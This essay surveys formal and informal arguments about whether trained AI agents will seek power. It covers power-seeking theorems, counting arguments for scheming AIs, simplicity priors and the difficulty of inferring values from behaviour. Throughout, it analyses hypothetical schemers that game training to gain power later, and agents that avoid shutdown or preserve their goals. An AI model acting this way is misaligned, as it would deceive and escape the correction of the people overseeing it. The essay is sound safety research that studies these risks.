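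The tendency depends on patience. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state, so if rewards are independent and identically distributed, Left and Right are equally likely to be best. Sometimes most reward functions favour an action that gives up POWER. For example, a driver at the first of four parking places on a one-way street keeps the most options by waiting there. But that place is the best in only a quarter of the possible rankings, so a patient driver usually moves on.

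### Shuffling the rewards

"Most reward functions" refers to a count of permutations and doesn't assume a uniform prior over reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) bases a more general theorem on this count. For example, the rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to outcomes A, B and C in six ways. In four of them, B or C gets the 10, so those four favour Right, which leads to B or C. Any three different numbers give the same count.

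The general theorem applies to any decision procedure, optimal or not, whose behaviour depends on an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if each setting that favours the first set has *n* permutations that favour the second, with no two ending at the same setting. Among all the permutations of a setting, at least *n* then favour the second set for every one that favours the first. In the example, *n* is 2 because we can swap A's reward with B's or with C's.

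An agent that always picks the worst outcome is retargetable too, and so is a learner that tries each action many times and then repeats the best one. A procedure that goes Left regardless of its setting is not retargetable, and neither is a learner that is too weak to reach the alternatives. For example, DQN, an early deep RL algorithm, never left the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so placing a reward outside that room could not have led it there. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks.

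Two correct counts of reward permutations can predict opposite behaviour, depending on what we permute. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every action except down leads to death. If we permute the rewards attached to actions, four fifths of the permutations favour an action other than down. If we permute the rewards attached to the situations the player might end up in, most permutations favour staying alive, and so favour down.

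Counting permutations still relies on the principle of indifference. Four of the six orderings favour Right whatever the agent wants, but this gives a probability of 2/3 only if the six orderings are equally likely. That assumption is weaker than a uniform prior over all reward functions, since the observer may still think the values 10, 5 and 0 far more likely than 10, 9 and 0. But it applies indifference to the labels of the outcomes, so the result depends on how the outcomes are listed. If three chairs in room A are listed as separate outcomes, only 48 of the 120 orderings favour Right. An observer who knows how often training produces agents that prefer A should use that frequency instead, and can do so while accepting the theorem.

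Turner and colleagues concede that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that the permutations without a bad incentive to seek power may be hard to specify.

### Random desires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally that intelligent agents with almost any final goal would seek survival, resources, better technology and the preservation of their goals, since these help with almost anything. This claim is called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examined it by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

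The model has an agent that maximises expected utility and a finite number of possible worlds, each with a score for how well it satisfies the agent. The observer expects the same score from every world, thinks each score is as likely to be above that expectation by any given amount as below it, and learns nothing about one world's score from another's. Each world includes the choice that led to it, so an agent that computes digits of π can dislike interrupting its calculations to seize more computers.

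In a one-off decision between two options, each is then equally likely to be the better one, even if the options are survival and destruction. Differences appear once there are three or more. An option with a certain result has a more variable expected utility than a gamble, which averages the scores of several worlds. If the scores follow one normal distribution, the standard deviation of an option's expected utility is proportional to

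$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world *W* if the agent takes option *A*. This is 1 for an option that leads to one world for certain, and 1/2 for an option that spreads its chances evenly over four. The more variable option comes top more often, and also bottom more often. The effect can be modest. Gallow illustrates it with three options that the agent would choose 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. With *n* options, none has a probability below $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three.

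These results are consistent with the 2/3 probability of going Right, because Right starts two plans. Going Right for B and going Right for C each beat Left half the time, but the better of the two beats Left two-thirds of the time. Gallow finds this bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, using a game in which the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes whose scores are drawn from the same distribution, the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

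Even odds between any two options are therefore weaker evidence against instrumental convergence than they seem. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 possible plans begin with building better tools. Even if either plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, the best of all 100 will very probably begin with building tools.

Keeping one's desires has the same structure as going Right. If the agent keeps its desires, it can later choose *a* or *b*, but if it changes them, its new desires will make it choose *a*. The agent therefore compares the one world where it changes its desires with the better of the two where it keeps them. If the scores of all three worlds are drawn from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

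A bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk death. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at once, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. Even with the biases that do exist, every particular action may be improbable. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Gallow assumes that values are drawn at random only for the sake of argument, and considers it a fair objection that training for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely than other desires.

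### Power without a particular distribution

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) assumes less about the draw. The observer's distribution over utility functions needn't be uniform, and the utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent. The distribution must treat all outcomes symmetrically, give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and give none to an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximises expected utility and is certain its utilities won't change. Symmetry alone keeps the probability of Right at 2/3, because it makes A, B and C equally likely to have the highest utility.

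Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. There are four ways to compare positions by this range, and they give different results for an agent with random utilities.

| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent prefers it to the other |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | more often than not |
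| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | with probability 1 |
| The other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | at least half the time |
| A range that extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of the other's | more often than not |

Survival usually belongs in one of the first two rows, because a destroyed agent faces a single lottery and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Gallow's model gives even odds for survival because it treats doing nothing and being destroyed as different worlds with independent scores. The disagreement is mostly about whether an agent might care how an outcome comes about. Tarsney accepts that an agent might, in which case the result in the second row would no longer be certain. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power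 than to like it, so some tendency to seek power could remain.

Most pairs of positions don't fit any row, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what random agents choose. The proof compares two kinds of control over ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the other nine with probability 1/9. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, scoring one outcome 0 and the others 1, expects 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, scoring one outcome 1 and the others 0, expects 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Both kinds of agent can come from a symmetric distribution, so an observer has to know which kind is more common, and symmetry doesn't determine that.

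The ranking problem matters less near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than having absolute power, and most will want something close to it unless getting it would mean giving up a lot or their prospects are already good. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and nobody comes near absolute power.

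Showing that power would be useful to an agent also doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad treats these as separate claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest, so an agent could find power very helpful and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it.

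### Trained agents

None of these models includes a learning process. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, added a simple one. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, drawn uniformly at random from the reward functions for which its trained behaviour is optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training.

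Training does not constrain the rewards of the new states, so shuffling them leaves a reward function that still fits. If one such function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit again and again makes avoiding shutdown best, because shutdown gives its reward only once. With *n* such states, avoiding shutdown is best under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the reward functions that fit, or 90% if there are nine. The proof assumes a patient agent, finitely many states and actions, and no negative rewards. The last condition excludes agents that expect only penalties and would gain by stopping early.

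Alexander Turner, who was lead author on both earlier papers, objected to this use of the theorems. He argues that reward in modern RL controls how strongly each update changes the network's parameters, and that training doesn't involve drawing a reward function at random and installing it as a goal. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted that reward changes how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations.

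Turner's example is a network that learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse tended to head for the top right and sometimes went for the cheese. A reward function drawn uniformly from those that fit the training would almost never predict this, because nearly all of them favour some unrelated place in a new maze. Turner had predicted it by asking what had coincided with reward during training. Turner now regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems, but still considers them informative about agents that choose by scoring outcomes.

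A defender of the theorems can accept the mouse result, because the theorems were not meant to predict where the mouse goes. If most goals favour keeping options open, an observer who is wrong about an agent's goal can still be right that it will keep its options open. Tarsney argues that such a tendency is worth taking seriously even if real goals aren't random, because intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal and developers can't easily be sure before deployment that training has removed a default tendency. On this view, a tendency shared by most goals matters unless we know that training selects the goals that lack it.

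This is a good reason to test for power-seeking, but it doesn't show how probable power-seeking is, because the number of exceptions doesn't measure how hard they are to reach. Suppose an agent can stop at any of a million steps, and its only reward comes from stopping at one particular step. When it reaches step 436, the rewarded step could be any of the 999,565 at which it can still stop, and carrying on is better for all but one of them. Yet a developer who wants it to stop there can simply reward it for doing so. Stopping everywhere that people would want a capable agent to stop is much harder to specify and check, so those exceptions may be harder to reach. To find out, we would need to know which goals training produces.

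## The argument from counting possible goals

Many people have tried to predict which goals training will produce by counting possible goals, without studying training in detail. The premise of a counting argument is that more of the possible goals have property X, and the conclusion is that the learned goal probably has X. In arguments about AI, X is usually that the developers didn't intend the goal.

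In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, stressed how many minds are possible. In a passage that Gyges quotes in *Counting Arguments and AI*, he considers all the minds whose design fits into a trillion bits and says that any claim about every such mind has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. In 2013 he added that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing that people see as worthwhile. The size of the space suggests that minds with strange goals are possible, which is roughly what the orthogonality thesis claims, but it doesn't show that anybody is likely to build one. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares the naive counting argument to a proof that nobody will ever build a car, on the grounds that almost no arrangement of car parts is a car.

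A better version grants that training rules out most goals, and counts only the goals that would still earn a high score.

### Four ways to collect gold coins

Carlsmith's version is about schemers, which are AIs that understand how their training works and try to score well in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A schemer has to care about what happens after the current episode, meaning the stretch of time whose outcomes training rewards or penalises, and has to expect that scoring well now will lead to that power. An AI that deceives people only because deception earns a higher score isn't a schemer.

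Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of AI that would score well.

| Kind of AI | What it wants | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | It wants the coins |
| Misgeneralised, but not gaming its training | Something that goes with coins, such as round gold things | Coins are the only round gold things it meets |
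| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | Coins earn reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything over the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness | A high score now helps it gain power later |

The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, goes as follows:

1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals and still score well, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
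3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The proviso in the second premise is significant, because scheming protects a goal only if training leaves the goals of a high-scoring AI mostly unchanged. Carlsmith imagines someone stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn a fortune for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their neurons to make them stack better. By the end, they might well be obsessed with bricks, or at least prefer different charities.

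Katja Grace, another AI researcher, objected that if every long-term goal leads to the same behaviour in training, a fact the argument relies on, then nothing in training keeps any one of them fixed. A schemer's goal could drift from paperclips to staples without reducing its reward, and an AI that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme. One way around the objection is to suppose that an AI might value its own survival whatever its later goals turn out to be. But that goal is much more specific than "almost anything", so this reply reduces the number of possible schemers the argument can count.

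### From a number to a probability

Carlsmith doesn't accept the step from 3 to 4 as it stands. Suppose Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he will probably still eat it. If we don't know what he prefers, we may be tempted to spread our probability over cuisines instead of restaurants, and then the ten-to-one ratio matters much less.

Some simple algebra shows what the step needs. Let $n_S$ be the number of schemer goals that score well and $n_N$ the number of other goals that do. Let $\bar p_S$ and $\bar p_N$ be the average probability that training produces any single goal of each kind. Then

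$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})}=\frac{n_S}{n_N}\times\frac{\bar p_S}{\bar p_N}$$

Counting gives us only the first fraction on the right. The fourth step follows if the second fraction is near 1, but we can't determine by counting whether it is. If we split each schemer goal in two, for example by treating wanting steel paperclips and wanting plastic ones as separate goals, the first fraction would double and the second would halve, so the odds wouldn't change.

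A very lopsided count may also be easy to overcome. Carlsmith supposes that there are $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every other goal, and that each small adjustment to the network during training can halve the remaining goals. A preference for non-schemers equivalent to only 100 of these adjustments would then cancel the ratio, and training a model with a trillion parameters may involve more than a million. Carlsmith made up the figure of $2^{100}$, but a bigger limitation is that adjustments help only if something in training separates schemers from the rest. Carlsmith thinks something might, because a schemer has to work out why a high score serves its long-term goal and keep checking for a chance to defect, and this extra reasoning could reduce its reward.

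Carlsmith endorses a version called the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility should get substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training won't select one. The number of goals that lead to a behavior still matters in this version. An AI could also game its training because it wants the staff at its lab to get raises, but Carlsmith gives that very little weight because so few goals lead to it. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and suspects that it may feel persuasive partly because people in the field discuss scheming so much.

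Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 25% for an AI somewhat better than humans, trained with standard methods on varied, lengthy real-world tasks. The estimate is conditional on the AI pursuing goals coherently and understanding its own situation. Carlsmith describes the number as a gut judgement rather than the output of a model.

### A parody about addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, mainly through a parody about overfitting. A network overfits when it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must implement a fairly specific function, but an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. More networks therefore overfit than do well on new examples, so by the parody's reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

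Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ pairs of numbers to add and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of the sums, right or wrong, to every pair, so there are

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 1.10\times10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

functions. The training set had 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those still leaves about $2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions that fit the training data perfectly.

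The actual network learned to add, but if training had picked one of these functions at random, with equal probability for each, the network would get any new problem right with probability 1 in 19,999. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute, but we can calculate an upper bound. With *m* new problems, there are at most $2^m$ ways to choose which ones the function gets right, and the chance of getting any particular half of them right is $19{,}999^{-m/2}$. The share is therefore below $(2/\sqrt{19{,}999})^m$, and since *m* is nearly 10⁸, that is less than one in $10^{184{,}000{,}000}$.

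Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better, although the counting argument suggests that larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more functions.

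The parody refutes the idea that training samples uniformly from the functions that fit. It also shows that an enormous first fraction is not an obstacle by itself, because in the addition case the second fraction was small enough to outweigh odds of more than $10^{184{,}000{,}000}$ to one.

It doesn't show that the second fraction is small for schemers. New addition problems are the same sort as the old ones, and a schemer would get them right too. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that for an AI capable of scheming, every goal is compatible with the training problems, because the best way to serve any goal is to give the right answers for now. Success on new problems of a familiar kind is strong evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't distinguish a schemer from a training saint.

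Belrose and Pope answer that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalising as people want, since otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. Other readers objected that this ignores the work of developers, who collect more varied data and train again when a network generalises badly, and release only the networks that pass their tests. That method works well for failures that people can see, but a schemer would try to hide them.

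### Whether there is a goal to count

Someone could accept all this about functions and still count goals, arguing that goals are what explain an AI's behaviour. Michael Huemer's restriction of indifference to explanatory variables might then allow a uniform prior over goals but not over functions. Belrose and Pope try to rule out this response with a second argument, about what goals are.

They use "goal realism" for the view that an AI's goal is a basic part of its mind. In this view, the AI has a slot that holds a goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns a large collection of heuristics triggered by different situations, and that people call some of the resulting patterns of behaviour goals. If reductionism is true, training doesn't fill any slot, and we learn nothing by counting the things that could go into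 one.

Belrose and Pope's best example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether the frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In the frog's world the dots are mostly flies, so both aims feed it equally well, and natural selection can't favor one over the other. Fodor concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope side with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who replied that there is no exact fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that catch flies where frogs live.

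This seems right about frogs, but it leaves open the practical question of how a system will behave in a new situation. A frog in a tank with black plastic beads will either snap at them or not, and the red-ball robot has to do something when it meets a blue ball, whether or not we say it has a goal. Belrose and Pope list as an open question which patterns of behaviour become more influential in situations unlike the training data.

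Systems that plan explicitly are the hardest case for reductionism. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, searches through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays a move that scores well. In the comments on Alexander Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one commenter cited programs of this type as systems that directly maximise reward. These programs do have something like a goal slot. If we changed the rule that scores the end of the game so that losing counted as winning, the same search procedure would look for ways to lose, although the program's learned tendencies to favour certain moves would interfere until we retrained them. Turner replied that AlphaZero, a later program of the same family, still played extremely well with its search switched off. Most of its skill was in those learned tendencies, which can't be cleanly separated into a goal and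 a procedure for pursuing it.

Belrose and Pope give their own example of a planner, a hospital system that has a language model generate *N* plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that with a larger *N*, the system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than cunning ways to avoid lawsuits. So an explicit objective inside a system needn't be the goal that best describes what the system does.

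But the example supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. An observer could have predicted the endless cleaning from knowing exactly how the classifier scores plans, but not from only watching the system produce sensible plans. The label "avoid lawsuits" is misleading because it badly describes what the classifier measures. The classifier's scores, together with the kinds of plans the language model tends to propose, still explain the behaviour.

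Carlsmith places people somewhere between having values that are cleanly separate from their abilities and having the two tangled together. People can usually reason their way to a decent attempt at an unfamiliar task, but they also take cookies from a jar without deciding to. Carlsmith expects AIs of roughly human ability to be mixed in the same way, which affects the odds of scheming. For example, two equally able people might apply for a job on a factory farm, one who loves animals and plans to donate the wages to animal charities, and another who simply enjoys the work. The second will probably do the job better, because the first will handle the animals less roughly and keep getting upset. If an AI's values and abilities are tangled like this, a schemer may score worse than an AI that likes the task, and training can then distinguish them. If they are cleanly separate, almost any long-term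 goal could produce the same score.

Whether realism or reductionism about goals is true affects the second fraction but doesn't determine it, because a realist can think that training favours some goals over others, and a reductionist can worry about the share of behaviour patterns that are dangerous outside training. Belrose and Pope later said they meant their reductionist argument as a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference, and that they don't deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. Turner's essay also left out AIs that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When asked about very long training on outcomes in varied environments, Turner replied that if you train for agency, "you might well get agency".

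### Replies to the parody

Carlsmith replied that it had been reasonable to give overfitting a "hefty" probability before the evidence came in. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and he ate out on Saturday. Chinese food is a good guess. Then we learn that he went golfing last week, in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrong about his leisure, but Carlsmith sees little reason to change the guess about his dinner without evidence about his taste in food. Carlsmith likewise wants critics to name the property that training favours and show that non-schemers have it and schemers lack it, but agrees that such evidence could quickly outweigh any count.

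This defends the hazy argument well but not the strict one, because anyone who took the count of functions literally would have been certain that the network couldn't learn to add. The restaurant story also makes the failure look less relevant than it is. Bob's taste in food may have nothing to do with his taste in leisure, but the same training process is responsible both for whether a network overfits and for whether it schemes. If counting was badly wrong about that process once, we should trust it somewhat less the next time.

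Evan Hubinger, one of the people who had made the counting argument for deception, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that each function has to be weighted by the network's prior, which is the probability that its parameters land on that function before it sees any data. His example is a set of points on a straight line. A great many programs continue the line, since we can take the shortest one and fill the rest of the memory with junk. This is true even though there seems to be only one way to continue the line and a great many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

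Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory, each set by a coin flip. If the rule for the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so $2^{900}$ settings continue the line. If a table of the points takes 600 bits, the other 400 determine what happens elsewhere, so all the memorising programs together have $2^{400}$ settings. There may be far more memorising *functions*, but the line is $2^{500}$ times as probable. A weighted count therefore predicts that networks generalise, and trained networks do tend to favour simple functions.

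Hubinger is right that the parody doesn't refute a count of this kind, but this may not always have been the argument. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger compared well-behaved models to Christians. Christ wants what God wants because he has the same internal structure, and there is only one way to have that. Martin Luther follows the Bible, and there are several ways to point at a Bible. Blaise Pascal can care about anything as long as he expects punishment for misbehaving, so there are a huge number of Pascals. Critics observed that in a real network even the one Christ-like model would correspond to an enormous number of parameter settings. A questioner at the talk asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or parameters. According to a comment on Turner's essay, Hubinger answered that the two don't match one to one but that it's "pretty close". The addition example shows that the match can be very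 far from one to one.

Weighting the count also makes the argument depend less on counting. Another reader of Belrose and Pope's essay illustrated this with a lottery. We can say that a ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. To apply Hubinger's correction to schemers, we would need to know how much of a network's parameter space leads to schemers and how much leads to everything else. Hubinger acknowledged that there is no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely.

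### Legs

Other defenders of counting gave up relying on any particular measure. One of them argued in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that every measure that seems reasonable gives most of the probability to AIs that care about something other than human values. This argument might rule out too much. An abstract analysis of networks doesn't predict speech synthesis either, or assistants that learned to follow instructions in English and then follow them in other languages, yet both exist.

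An online exchange in May 2026 took up the same reply. A post used Bertrand's chords to argue that the share of friendly goals depends on how we lay out the space of goals, much as Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on some maps. A commenter answered that the same problem arises for the choice of layout, because there are many possible layouts and minds that value human happiness take up little room in almost all of them. The post's writer replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and open to the same objection. That seems correct, since the layouts need a weighting just as Bertrand's ways of drawing a chord do.

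The commenter then made the claim more definite by considering every possible setting of a gigantic network's parameters at a fixed precision. The commenter argued that a few settings would give a superintelligence, and only an extremely small fraction of those would give a friendly one. To make friendliness likely, we would have to build a great deal of specific information into the probabilities.

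The writer thought this a more reasonable starting point, but answered with a comparison to biology. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small share would produce one with legs, because most would produce blobs of brain or some other thinking tissue. By the commenter's reasoning, we should be amazed to find an animal that is smarter than a mouse and has legs. But natural selection produces legs quite readily, and the writer argued that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces the property "doesn't kill us" just as readily.

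Gyges reaches a similar view by comparison with creationist arguments that useful proteins are too rare to have evolved. The pigment protein that lets us see green would be very hard to assemble from scratch, but it is about 96% similar to the one for red, and evolution can get from one to the other in small steps. AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier AI systems, which are the kind of specific information the commenter said we would have to add. The commenter largely agreed, and gave openly invented odds that a superintelligent network is friendly: about 1 in $10^{9999}$ for a random network, perhaps 20% for one that starts from a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. If the odds change that much, the final estimate depends almost entirely on judgements about training.

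The comparison with legs is weak in one respect. Legs help an animal wherever it walks, so selection can favour them directly. Training can favour a friendly goal over a schemer's only if the two goals make the AI behave differently in training, or if the network acquires one more easily than the other. Human text doesn't guarantee such a difference, because a schemer also needs to know a great deal about what people value to pass as friendly. But the schemer's extra reasoning or its lack of interest in the work might make enough of a difference.

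The disagreement is therefore mostly about the fourth step of the strict argument. Few critics deny that a very wide range of goals could motivate a schemer if scheming paid off. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and a commenter on Turner's essay put it closer to 5% for large models with only light RL. Carlsmith's 25% is for more agentic systems, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable. But a better count of the possible goals wouldn't bring the estimates closer together, because the disagreement is over how likely training is to produce a schemer's goal rather than another that scores equally well.

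## Whether simpler values are more likely

When several goals would earn the same score in training, one popular guess is that the learner ends up with the simplest. A simplicity prior turns this guess into numbers. It gives more probability to whatever has a shorter description in a chosen language, usually a programming language. A value function whose shortest description takes *L* bits gets the weight

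$$2^{-L}$$

Choosing each bit, a 0 or a 1, by flipping a coin would produce any particular *L*-bit program with probability 2^−*L*, which is the weight the prior gives it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a value that takes 100 bits is 1,024 times as probable as one that takes 110. Unlike a uniform prior, this prior can also cover an infinite list of values. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program in the language is the beginning of a longer one.

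### Which language?

The length of the shortest program that outputs something is its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. The invariance theorem limits how much this length depends on the language. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that, for every value function *v*,

$$K_A(v)\le K_B(v)+c$$

This is because an interpreter written in A can run programs written in B. Putting that interpreter in front of a description of *v* in B gives a description of *v* in A. The interpreter's length, *c*, is the same for every *v*.

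But *c* can be arbitrarily large, and even a small *c* can greatly change the odds. If a change of language makes one value's description 20 bits longer (less than three characters of ordinary text) and leaves its rival's unchanged, the odds between them shift by a factor of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that someone could design a language in which their preferred answer is written as the single symbol 0. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

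How simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to describe it. In a language whose basic terms are a camera's colour readings, "red" is short and "ball" is long, while a language built for a robot hand with touch sensors would reverse that. This dependence is often tolerable for ordinary prediction, because data can make up for a bad start. A hypothesis that starts 20 bits behind its rival catches up after 20 observations if it predicts each one with certainty and the rival gives each one even odds. But ambiguous training doesn't provide observations that separate the hypotheses in this way.

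Belrose and Pope make a related complaint in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to judge which hypotheses are likely. The prior is only informative if we have an independent reason to choose the language. For a neural network, finding such a reason means looking at what networks do.

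### Are human values too long to be likely?

Human values look very improbable under a simplicity prior. People care about friendship, fairness, privacy, novelty and good food, and how they trade these off depends on the situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite writers in computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics who argue that such values are complex. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing them adequately takes a million bits and describing "make as many paperclips as possible" takes a thousand. The prior odds in favour of paperclips are then $2^{999{,}000}$ to one.

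A version of this argument supports the worry about schemers, because a schemer's long-term goal could be very simple, whereas a well-behaved AI needs a more specific, and therefore more complex, goal.

The usual reply is that if a learner already models people, it needs little extra information to specify human values. A language model has to predict what people write, so it already contains much information about what they want. We should then count only the extra bits needed to pick out those wants, *K*(*v* | *M*), where *M* is the model of the world. The learner needs something like a pointer to "what these people want" rather than a million bits.

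The reply seems right about the million bits, but it doesn't show that human values are more likely. A model of the world also contains paperclips, so a pointer to paperclips is short too. The enormous gap disappears because a paperclip-maximiser has to get through training. If people score its answers on many subjects, it can only earn high scores by working out what those people want, so it needs much the same model of them as an AI that shares their values. That model is the long part of both descriptions, so it cancels. The remaining difference is between the lengths of the two pointers, plus the extra bits the paperclip-maximiser needs to connect good answers now with paperclips later. This could be a few dozen bits in either direction, and as we saw earlier, even a 20-bit difference due to the choice of language can have a large effect.

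The cancellation depends on the training. The red-ball robot can succeed without any model of people, so human values would add a lot of complexity to it.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, "what people want", "what people say they want" and "what people rate highly after a quick look" are about equally short pointers, and they agree in most of training. Second, a pointer needs something to point at, and a model might predict everything people do without containing any part that corresponds to their values as opposed to their habits and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed how serious this second problem is.

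### Values and mistakes in the same behaviour

They split a person into two parts. The reward function *R* scores outcomes, as a value function does here. The planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy, meaning a choice of action for every situation, and it contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. The person's actual policy is then

$$\pi=p(R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann help the observer, who wants to recover *R*, by assuming perfect knowledge of π. The observer can therefore already predict every action and gains nothing by watching longer.

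Knowing π alone does not rule out any reward function. For any reward function *R*, a planner that ignores *R* and always outputs π fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with *R*. This could have severe consequences for an assistant that tries to help, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple pairs. It fails for the following reasons.

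1. From any pair that fits, we can compute π by applying *p* to *R*. This takes only a short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
2. From π, we can build several silly pairs with only a few more bits. One is a planner that always outputs π, together with a reward function that gives everything zero. Another is a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, together with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward.
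3. These silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.
4. Reversing both parts of any pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged. Define −*p* as the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, and the description needs only two extra minus signs.

Ann says she wants to eat less sugar but takes a biscuit every afternoon. Several accounts of her values predict this same behaviour.

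| What Ann wants | How Ann chooses |
|---|---|
| Good health, and some pleasure from biscuits | Sensibly, except that temptation wins in the afternoon |
| Nothing | By a fixed list of habits |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what she does at each moment | Always picks what she likes least |
| Bad health, and no biscuits | Pursues the opposite of what she wants, except in the afternoon, when her dislike of biscuits makes her take one |

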